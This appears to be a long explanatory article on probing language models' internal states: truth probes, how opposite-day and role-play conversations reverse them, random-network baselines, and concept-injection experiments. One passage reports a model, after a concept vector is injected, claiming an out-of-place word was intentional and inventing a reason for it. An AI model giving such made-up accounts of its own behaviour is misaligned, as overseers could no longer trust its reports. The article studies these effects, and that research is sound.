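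Slocum and colleagues found little sign that models discount unreliable sources as a careful reader would. They rewrote their documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and the models absorbed the claims about equally well. It mattered much more whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly. Slocum and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that models can learn to favour sources that look trustworthy, so the result may not hold for ordinary training. The markers in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment did affect what models stored, but they distinguished useful text from junk rather than true text from false.

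The training data ends at a cut-off date but the world keeps changing, so a state can lose information about the present without itself changing. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that X has moved its capital to the other city since the cut-off. The state then matches the current capital 86% of the time instead of 95%, and the information it carries about the capital falls from 0.71 to 0.42 bits.

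Training text covers many periods, so a model may have learned several answers to the same question. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined how four models choose the answer that was right in a particular year. If the prompt names the year, that information can reach the subject's vector and make it favour the attribute from that time, or it can go directly to the last token and affect the choice there. The models used both routes for most questions. But naming a year after the training cut-off cannot retrieve a fact that the training text didn't contain.

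Slocum and colleagues had this problem with events after the cut-off. Before any new training, their model often preferred the false versions, because many of the true events had been surprising. For example, the Assad government in Syria fell, but someone with only the older news would have expected the false version, in which it stayed in power. In about half of cases, the model declined to answer, saying the event was after its cut-off. Old text can still support a good guess about later events, but mainly when things carry on as before.

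## Do the states follow the facts or what the conversation says?

A conversation sometimes contradicts the training text. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of pages that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a user tells it that the capital is Sydney. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different messages lead to different states, so the user's claim affects the state. The weights still connect Australia with Canberra, so the same state may also carry that fact. Researchers can test which of the two is easier to read from the state by training a probe to detect truth and then changing the conversation.

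### Finding a truth direction

Researchers begin with statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". In the simplest method, which Marks and Tegmark (2024) used in *The Geometry of Truth*, they average the last-token states of the true statements and subtract the average of the false ones:

w = (mean state of true statements) − (mean state of false statements)

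The resulting vector w is a truth direction. It works like a linear probe whose coefficients are the entries of w, and a high score counts as "true". An ordinary linear probe differs only in that its coefficients are trained to best predict the labels.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a small neural network as their probe. Their 6,084 statements covered six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With states from the middle layer of Llama 2-7b, the probe averaged 83% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

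Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far apart. If p₁ and p₂ are the probe's outputs for a pair, training minimises

(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

This method often classified more than 80% of items correctly, though only 62.1% with GPT-J, the one left-to-right model in the study.

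Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods with LLaMA 30b and found that they failed on simple negations. Probes trained on labelled statements got 81% to 83% of scientific facts right, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have done better. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised the score to between 53% and 60%.

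Scores this far below 50% still carry some information, because reversing every verdict would make about 60% of them correct. A plausible explanation is that the probes detected whether a statement's words belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the statement also contains "doesn't".

The method without labels reached at most 57% accuracy. In the last layer, its probe gave an average of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to statements with one. The probe was detecting negation, which satisfies the training rule regardless of which statements are true.

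Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training data cannot fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and most people also believe those statements and can easily check them online. A probe that detected "true or asserted in textbooks" would score just as well on them. Consistency doesn't distinguish truth from other properties either, because for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1.

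Later work has made some progress. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) cites two studies. Bürger and colleagues (2024) traced the failure on negations to truth occupying two dimensions of the state instead of one, and Bao and colleagues (2025) found more consistent truth directions in more capable models. The problem with negation may therefore be solvable, but truth still overlaps with properties such as common belief.

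### Opposite day and role-play

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, made by their employer, Google. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied both possible answers in turn, and read the state at the token for "Yes" or "No". They trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions, with no earlier conversation in the context, and tested it on the rest. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, their measure was

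margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

A positive margin means that the factual answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that the non-factual ones do.

In the first experiment, a user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two sample questions with inverted answers followed. The announcement alone greatly reduced the gap between factual and non-factual answers, and the gap was negative after the sample questions. A direction trained on ethical questions reversed in the same way. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, although less cleanly.

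The probe may have been tracking which answer the user wanted, which is the true answer in ordinary conversations but the false one on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the answers by the real facts, and found a direction that worked in both conditions. So the state still carried the facts on opposite day in a form that a linear probe could read, and the original probe had been using the wrong direction.

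Even the new direction reversed during role-play. The researchers replayed two scripts to Gemma as if it had written the model's part. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative.

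The model's own answers changed in a similar pattern. The table gives the share that were factual (these are not the probe's scores).

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness script | After the chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
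| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The consciousness results depend on treating "No" as the factual answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). Some philosophers would dispute that answer, so the chakras script is the clearer case.

Several comparisons suggest the role matters more than the topic. When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the result was similar. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious. The researchers also added an exchange to the chakras script in which the user asks for a review of the conversation and the model criticises its own answers. This moved the margin substantially back towards the facts,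 but not above zero.

The reversal appeared in nearly all the layers where the probe could read factuality reliably, starting about a third of the way through the model. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and largely absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, perhaps only because the smaller model is worse at processing a long conversation. Probes trained by the method of Burns and colleagues were less robust, and after a long conversation they often scored below chance even on general science questions.

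Lampinen and colleagues also changed the model's internal state just before it answered. They found that pushing the state in one direction made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation. The same push made "Yes" less likely after the chakras script, but it had much the same effect as before when it followed the consciousness script. The main experiments don't show whether the truth direction affects the model's answers, because the researchers supplied the answer before reading the states. They also tested only a few conversations.

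If a probe's verdict is "false" exactly where it used to be "true", its score can carry as much information as before, because a reader who knows about the reversal can correct for it. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can predict prices well by reversing the uncle's advice, but those predictions are not the uncle's opinions. Similarly, recovering facts from a state with a probe does not show that the model uses the state as a record of those facts.

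### Adding documents to the context

A document can contradict what a model learned in training, even without role-play. Adarsh and colleagues studied this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they instructed the model to either support or refute it, with or without a relevant document, and read the model's internal state just before it wrote its first word. They subtracted the state for the false response from the state for the true one and called the difference a truth vector. They then measured the angle between the truth vectors with and without the document.

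The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and narrowed in the middle layers, but never reached zero. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, documents that contradicted the model's training turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than unrelated or meaningless text did. Documents that agreed with its training turned the vector between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than that text did. Dense legal documents also turned the vector less than the unrelated text did. In the two smallest models, a document's relevance mostly affected the vector's length rather than its direction.

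Despite its name, this vector carries little information about truth. For a true statement, it is the "support" state minus the "refute" state, and for a false statement it is the reverse. Relabelling a statement therefore reverses both of its vectors, with and without the document, and leaves the angle between them unchanged. Every angle and ratio of lengths in the study would be the same if all the labels were wrong. The results show that a contradicting document changes the difference between the "support" and "refute" states, but they don't show whether the state follows the document or what the model learned in training.

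### Truth or recall

A truth probe may detect something other than truth even when the conversation isn't misleading. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, but pointed out that some of the false statements were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They replaced the false statements with ones the model rated about as likely as the true versions, and left out facts the model seemed not to have learned. With Llama 2-7b, the probe's average accuracy fell from 83% to 77%, ranging from 93% for cities to 63% for animals.

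In a harder test, Servedio and colleagues used the models' own answers. They asked a model each trivia question ten times and kept those it answered correctly about half the time. GPT-4o mini graded the answers. Probes trained and tested on these answers were only 59% accurate for Llama 2-7b. If half the statements are true and the probe makes both kinds of error equally often, 59% accuracy corresponds to about 0.02 bits of information about whether a statement is true, compared with about 0.34 bits for 83% accuracy and 0.22 bits for 77%.

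The two models in this study were small and old by current standards, and the researchers chose questions on which the model's answers varied. The models may have learned little about the right answers to these questions, in which case no probe could do well. Gekhman and colleagues had more success with their probe, but they compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so it didn't need one threshold that worked for every question.

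In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that the states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and only weakly whether the answer is right. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model answer questions about his early career, but it can also lead it to name Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu.

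They tested this with 12,293 factual prompts built from Wikidata, an online database. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the answer as an associated error, meaning it relied on something the model had learned about the subject. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

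Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to tell correct answers from each kind of error. The figures below are the chance that a probe scores a correct answer higher than an error (guessing would give 50%).

| What the score is based on | Associated errors (Llama) | Unassociated errors (Llama) | Associated errors (Mistral) | Unassociated errors (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the last token | 69% | 93% | 63% | 92% |
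| State at the subject's name | 65% | 91% | 57% | 81% |
| Probability of the answer | 49% | 86% | 46% | 89% |

The contrast also appeared when Llama was trained to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but after training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new ones. Associated errors are also most common where users might least expect them, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects but only 1% of answers about the least popular.

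Part of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated when the subject's name strongly influenced the answer. The name also strongly influences correct answers, so it is unsurprising that the states behind the two are similar. But Cheang and colleagues also found that corrupting the states at the name and at the last token affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways, which is partly independent evidence that the model produces both by a similar process.

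The 69% score is still well above chance, so the states carry some information about truth as well as recall. It may be an underestimate, because the last-token probe read only the final layer. In the replication by Servedio and colleagues, the middle layer of Llama 2-7b gave 83% accuracy and the final layer 73%.

Whether the model has seen a name before also affects what a truth probe learns. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used states from 16 models to compare two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false about the real world: statements about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

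Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled one kind of these other statements as true and retrained it. Relabelling the statements with invented names changed up to 40% of the probe's classifications, compared with at most 8.2% for the fictional statements. The model's states stayed the same, so these changes came entirely from the labels. A probe's boundary between true and false therefore depends partly on how researchers label statements that are neither, especially when the names in them are new to the model.

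### Three explanations and how to test them

The states may encode what is true within the conversation. In a role-play where chakras have spiritual power, the states may follow the fiction about chakras while their encoding of general science stays the same. This would also explain why the margin changed with each speaker in the argument about consciousness. Lampinen and colleagues favour a similar account, in which the states adapt to the role the model is playing. They caution against calling this a change of belief.

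Alternatively, the real facts may remain in the state, in a direction that the probe doesn't use. This happened on opposite day, when retraining the probe recovered them. Propositional probes likewise still recovered what a text said after an instruction to answer the opposite. Lampinen and colleagues didn't retrain their probe on role-play, so the facts may survive there too. The partial recovery after the model's self-criticism doesn't show whether they did, because the model could have recalled the facts from its unchanged weights even if the earlier states no longer carried them in a readable form.

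The probe may instead track recall or plausibility. This fits the failures on negated statements and associated errors, but it explains the role-play results less well. A story about a conscious language model shares many words and ideas with a conversation about consciousness, yet the story had much less effect. But plausibility could also mean what the current speaker is likely to say, which is hard to distinguish from truth within the fiction.

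To test whether a model's states still carry the facts during role-play, researchers could train a probe on many role-play conversations, with answers labelled by the real facts, and test it on conversations about new topics. Some characters in the training set would need to tell the truth, or the probe might just label everything a character claims as false. If the probe worked in conversations where the ordinary truth direction reverses, the facts would still be in the states in usable form. If it failed but a similar probe could read what was true in the fiction, that would favour the view that the states follow the conversation, although a more powerful probe might still recover the facts.

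Having the model play a character who lies would test whether the probe tracks truth within the fiction or what the speaker is likely to say. Suppose the model plays a thief who has hidden a ring in a drawer and plans to tell a detective that it is on a shelf. The probe should score "drawer" higher if it tracks truth within the fiction, and "shelf" higher if it tracks the expected answer. The ring doesn't exist, so no fact from training could determine the result.

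A test for recall needs both false claims with strong associations and true claims with weak ones. The false claims would link a famous person to a familiar place, like the one about Obama and Chicago. The true claims would link a person to a place rarely mentioned with them, provided the model had learned these facts. Cheang and colleagues tested strongly associated false claims but did not separate out weakly associated true ones. If a probe scored the false claims higher than the true ones, it would be tracking association more than truth.

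## How do the states of an untrained network, or states set at random, compare?

Probes often score well above chance on the states of an untrained network. A good score on a trained model is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned in training until someone has run the same probe on an untrained network.

### Untrained states and random vectors

"Random internal states" can mean the states that a randomly initialised network computes from real text (untrained states). It can also mean vectors that a researcher generates at random, independently of any text (random vectors).

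Untrained states carry as much mutual information about the context as trained ones do, because the injectivity theorem also holds for random starting weights. In the Leeds example, an untrained network's state carries the full 0.53 bits about the rain. Untrained states can also carry information about geography. Suppose each context is a city's name and the variable is the city's latitude. The state determines the name and the name determines the latitude, so a reader with an atlas and unlimited computing power could work out the exact latitude from an untrained state.

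Most probing experiments vary the context and keep one set of weights. In these experiments, mutual information is already at its maximum before training, so it can't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. Training does add information in the coin-toss example, where the prompt is the same in both worlds and only the weights differ.

Random vectors carry no information about the context or the world. If a probe reads "rain" from half of them and "dry" from the other half, it will match the weather in Leeds on about half of all days. These matches are luck, because the same vector was just as likely to come up in the opposite weather.

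### What a limited reader can use

Intercepted encrypted messages can carry a lot of mutual information about an enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decipher them, but an ordinary reader without the key learns almost nothing from them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use this contrast in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* to motivate a measure of information that depends on the reader as well as the message.

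Let V be the set of prediction rules available to the reader, such as all linear probes. A rule f takes a state s and assigns a probability f[s](w) to each possible value w of the fact W. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

H_V(W|S) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[s](w)]

E is the average over cases, and inf is the lowest value that the rules can reach or approach. H_V(W|∅) is the same quantity for a reader who sees no state. The usable information is the difference:

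I_V(S → W) = H_V(W|∅) − H_V(W|S)

If V, the set of allowed prediction rules, contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions of a number such as latitude, with errors that follow a bell curve of fixed width, usable information is proportional to R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. An R² score from a linear probe therefore estimates usable information on a different scale.

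Deciphering a message increases its usable information. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says it is not one. They disagree only about wording, since the inequality concerns mutual information, not usable information. Training can similarly make the information in text more usable.

A simple stand-in for an untrained network would give each of 600 cities its own fixed random vector of 1,000 numbers. Suppose half of the cities are north of the equator. Each vector is unique to its city, so it carries 1 bit of information about the city's hemisphere. A linear probe trained on 500 of the cities gets all 500 right, because it has more coefficients than cities and can fit any set of labels. It gets only about half of the other 100 right, because their vectors are unrelated to the ones it was trained on. If a trained model encoded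 latitude along one direction of its states, the probe could find that direction from the 500 cities and use it on the rest.

Usable information is defined for a reader who already has the best rule for the whole population. If only these 600 cities existed, a linear rule could fit them all, and the usable information would be one bit. With a million places, no linear rule with 1,000 coefficients could do much better than guessing, and the usable information would be close to zero. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from a sample approaches the true value as the sample grows, though the guarantee is looser for more flexible sets of rules.

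Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, report a case of such memorisation. They froze a randomly initialised transformer and trained only its output layer, which works like a linear probe on the final states. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199. The network got 47.9% of the training problems right but only 0.4% of the test problems, where guessing would get about 0.5%.

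An untrained network's states for real text are less arbitrary than the random vectors for the 600 cities. San Diego and San Antonio share a token, and even an untrained network always starts from the same vector for that token. A probe can learn from its training examples that places called "San" are often in the Americas and apply this to held-out cities. Researchers therefore have to measure how much information an untrained network provides instead of assuming that it provides none.

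### Randomising the labels

Control tasks test whether a probe is memorising by randomising the labels and leaving the language model unchanged. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probes used the states of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. A linear probe got 97.2% right and a small neural-network probe got 97.3%. When each word type had a random tag instead, the linear probe got 71.2% and the neural-network probe 92.8%. Nearly all of the neural-network probe's success on the real task could therefore have come from memorising each word's tag. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced its score on the random tags to 80.6% and barely changed its score on the real ones.

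The probes did well on random tags because most words in the test text had also appeared in the training text. A probe cannot do better than chance on a word it has never seen, because each word's random tag is independent of the others. A probe for geography can likewise memorise cities if the same ones appear in training and testing, even when the sentences differ. Testing only on cities left out of training prevents this.

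Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, at 97.2% and 96.6%. But the second layer was more selective: its probes were 31.4 points more accurate on real tags than on random ones, compared with 26.0 points for the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can recognise individual words more easily in the first layer, which could account for its small lead in accuracy.

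For tasks where the answer is a number, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) describes a similar control. The researchers shuffled the target values among the examples, retrained the probe, and averaged its error over ten repetitions. They then calculated

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task)

If a probe misses by 1,000 km on average with the real locations and by 4,000 km with shuffled ones, the error reduction is 0.75.

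*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe. Its method, which uses a trained prompt instead of a separate probe, got 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the study's other tests pointed the opposite way. Each word's identity determines its random tag, so a probe can learn the tags only from states that identify the words. Low selectivity may therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can recognise words from the states.

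### Counting the cost of a probe

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much the probe had to learn to achieve it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for both by treating probing as a communication problem. Alice has a set of states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

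In one version, called the online code, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any help from the states. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the message for the next block. They then retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ of them in the first block, the total length is

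L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | states)

where p_i is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the states have a simple relation to the labels, the probe finds it early and the message is short. If it has to memorise each word separately, the message is long even if the final accuracy is high.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison on ELMo with a larger neural probe. At the embedding layer, where the vectors do not yet depend on context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But sending the random tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Accuracy at this layer was misleading for eight of the ten probe designs, while the number of bits, called the description length, was always lower for the real tags.

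They also compared trained ELMo with a version that kept its trained embeddings but had random weights in every layer above them. The table gives the probe's accuracy and online code length for the first of those layers.

| Task | Embeddings alone | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3%, 462,000 bits | 95.7%, 294,000 bits | 97.8%, 192,000 bits |
| Types of phrase | 75.9%, 1,149,000 bits | 77.6%, 1,081,000 bits | 86.4%, 570,000 bits |
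| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9%, 60,000 bits | 90.7%, 65,000 bits | 92.9%, 51,000 bits |

For parts of speech, the random layer achieved about 60% of the trained layer's saving. A word's neighbours help determine its part of speech, and even random weights mix information from neighbouring words into the word's state. For types of phrase, the random layer achieved only about 12% of the saving, so training contributed much more. The method is fallible, since in the third task a different way of calculating description length made the second random layer look slightly better than the trained one.

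### Randomising the weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that some patterns in the states of a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model from Google, correlated with whether film reviews were positive. This reproduces an effect from the 2009 study that gave the paper its name. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested so many locations that some matched by chance, and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for this.

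A standard statistical correction removes weak correlations like these. It does not help when a result is far above chance but no better than an untrained network would produce. For those cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a randomisation test. Researchers score the trained model, then randomise the weights of B copies and apply exactly the same analysis to each. The p-value is

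p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get just below 0.05.

The first experiment tested whether a linear probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers averaged BERT's states over each of 1,000 sentences and compared the model with 100 randomised copies. The probe did much better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish that model from the copies at any layer. This is probably because an average of untrained states still reveals which words a sentence contains, and a word such as "terrible" is often enough to classify the review. Training may still have contributed, since the trained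 model's advantage over the copies tended to grow in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

In the second experiment, which used parts of speech and 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies. The other layers still contained information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available from the embeddings.

The third experiment tested for the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through the random layers. The random layers made location harder to read, but probably didn't erase it.

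The score was slightly better with trained layers than with random ones. By the final layers, the gap was about 25 times the typical variation among the random copies, so it is very unlikely to be chance. It can still be small, because the random copies scored so similarly. Most of what the probe could read about location in this model was already there before the layers processed the input. Larger models may differ, since 160 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

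Randomising the weights can also expose problems in methods that don't use labels. One such method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each internal state from a few components chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each component corresponds to a recognisable concept. To check this, they have a language model describe the text that activates a component, then test whether the description can be used to pick out the tokens that activate it.

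Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with two re-randomised versions, one of which kept the trained embeddings. In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

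Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred. This broke the connection between the states and the text, as drawing the states themselves at random does, and the descriptions then worked little better than chance. Noise is therefore a much easier baseline to beat than an untrained network.

The components differed in a way that the scores did not reflect. In the random networks, most components responded to one or a handful of tokens, at every depth. In the trained network, components in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as components for abstract concepts would. A description such as "this component responds to the word 'river'" scores well because it is accurate, but even an untrained network can have such a component. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve, or may even amplify, structure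 that is already in language, where most words and topics are absent from most sentences. They do not settle how this happens.

### What to randomise

The choice of what to randomise determines what a comparison can show.

| What researchers randomise | What a higher score for the original suggests |
|---|---|
| The label of each word type | The probe does more than recognise words |
| All the weights | Training made the fact easier to read |
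| The weights above the embeddings | The trained layers add something to the trained embeddings |
| Each token's vector, afresh at every occurrence | The result depends on the text |
| The axes of the state, by rotating it | The fact is tied to particular numbers in the state |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests the last option, rotating the states. This is useful for checking a claim that one particular number in the state tracks a fact, but not for checking a linear probe, because the probe can adjust its coefficients to undo the rotation.

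The Pythia experiment on places kept the trained embeddings, so a wholly untrained network would probably score much lower than the R² of 0.38. With the embeddings randomised too, the probe would have had little to work with beyond the word pieces that place names share. The comparison therefore isolates the contribution of the later layers and leaves out what the model learned in its embeddings.

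Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings and output layer of their networks, leaving the layers in between at their random starting values. With states of 1,024 numbers, these networks scored 100% on the addition task where training the output layer alone had failed. They also scored 100% on adding ten-digit numbers, finding a marked item in a list, and checking whether brackets balance. Zhong and Andreas conclude that random layers already contain useful computations, and that training the embeddings finds a way to encode the input that uses them.

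Networks with random middle layers were much worse than fully trained ones at storing arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer networks to memorise a table of 262,144 random entries. A fully trained network memorised 80.5% of them, and one with random middle layers memorised 4.5%. The fully trained network also stored more per trainable parameter, 2.88 bits compared with 0.41. Random layers may happen to support a rule-based calculation such as addition, but a fact such as a particular person's birthplace has to come from data.

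Controls with random labels can test different claims, depending on how the labels are assigned. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning will lead it to the right answer when it answers directly. States from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control gave every state at the same position the same random label, to test whether the probe uses anything beyond position. A second control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe can distinguish successes from failures there. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores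 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Comparing two scores can still miss what a state adds. Suppose a probe on the embeddings and a probe on a later layer each identify the right continent for 80% of cities. They might be right about the same cities, in which case the later layer adds little, or about different ones, in which case a reader with both could do much better than 80%. Conditional usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes, measures this directly. If B is the baseline, such as the embeddings, it is

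I_V(S → W | B) = H_V(W|B) − H_V(W|S, B)

A limited reader can still gain from a state that depends entirely on the baseline, because the network may have done a calculation that the reader can't.

### Random vectors in a working model

A random vector carries no information about the text, but replacing part of a model's state with one can still affect the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether Claude models could detect such changes. The researchers recorded a model's state just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average state for other words, and treated the result as a vector for the concept of bread. They then added this vector to the model's states in an unrelated conversation, a procedure they call concept injection.

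The researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the same vectors did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general push towards agreement does not explain the result. A trial counted as successful only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept's name, so it could not have inferred the injection from seeing that name in its own answer.

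Random vectors had a weaker effect than concept vectors. The model detected none of them until the researchers made them about four times as strong as the concept vectors in the main experiment, and then it detected only 9 in 100. The words it named on these trials had no clear pattern and included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Anthropic's researchers suspect that the model made these words up, even where it had correctly detected a disturbance. On the main test, models trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns them into assistants, made correct detections at a rate no higher than their rate of false alarms.

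Injection breaks the rule that the state depends only on the context and the weights. If v is the injected vector and α its strength, the state at that layer becomes

S′ = f(C; θ) + αv

With the context and weights fixed, the state S′ still varies with the injected vector v, so I(v;S′|C) can be positive. The state then carries information that its context lacks, but that information is about what the researcher chose to inject. Adding the bread vector gives no information about any real loaf, and a random vector that happened to equal the model's usual state for Paris would not be evidence about Paris either.

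Anyone with the weights and the context can recover the injected vector αv exactly by computing the ordinary state and subtracting it from the altered one. The model's own reports provide far less information about the injection. If researchers inject a concept in half of all trials and the model detects 20% of the injections with no false alarms, each report provides on average about 0.11 bits about whether an injection took place. The detection rate for the strong random vectors gives about 0.05 bits, again assuming no false alarms.

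Injecting a state can also make the model give a false account of its own earlier behaviour. The researchers put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When they also injected the "bread" vector into the states before that word, the model was more likely to answer that the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. This suggests that the model's answer depended on its earlier states, which the injection had changed to indicate an intention that the conversation had not produced.

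## Do decoded maps, dates and feelings show more than word association?

The name "Timbuktu" doesn't state the town's latitude. If a probe can decode the latitude from the state a model computes for the name alone, the information must have come from training, except for any clues in the spelling. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reported that probes could do this for tens of thousands of places, and it is the leading evidence that internal states carry information about the world beyond the context.

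### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, and the names and years of death of 37,539 historical figures. Four smaller collections covered places in the United States, places in New York City, creative works such as songs and films, and newspaper headlines. They ran each name through Meta's Llama-2 models, kept the state at the name's last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. Their training method, ridge regression, chooses the coefficients that minimise

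Σ (true value − predicted value)² + λ Σ (coefficient)²

The second term penalises large coefficients, which limits how much a probe with thousands of them can memorise.

On held-out names, the probe for Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.88 for places and 0.79 for years of death, so it accounted for most of the variation in both. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 0.91 and 0.84. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They were much lower for places in New York City, at 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger one, probably because few people write about a particular school or bridge. Asking for the location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

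To test whether the model uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. In Llama-2-7B, the activation of one such neuron correlated with the release dates of creative works at 0.77. They fixed this activation at a range of values while the model completed sentences of the form "[title] by [artist] was written in 19". The predicted decade changed in all three examples, a song, a film and a book.

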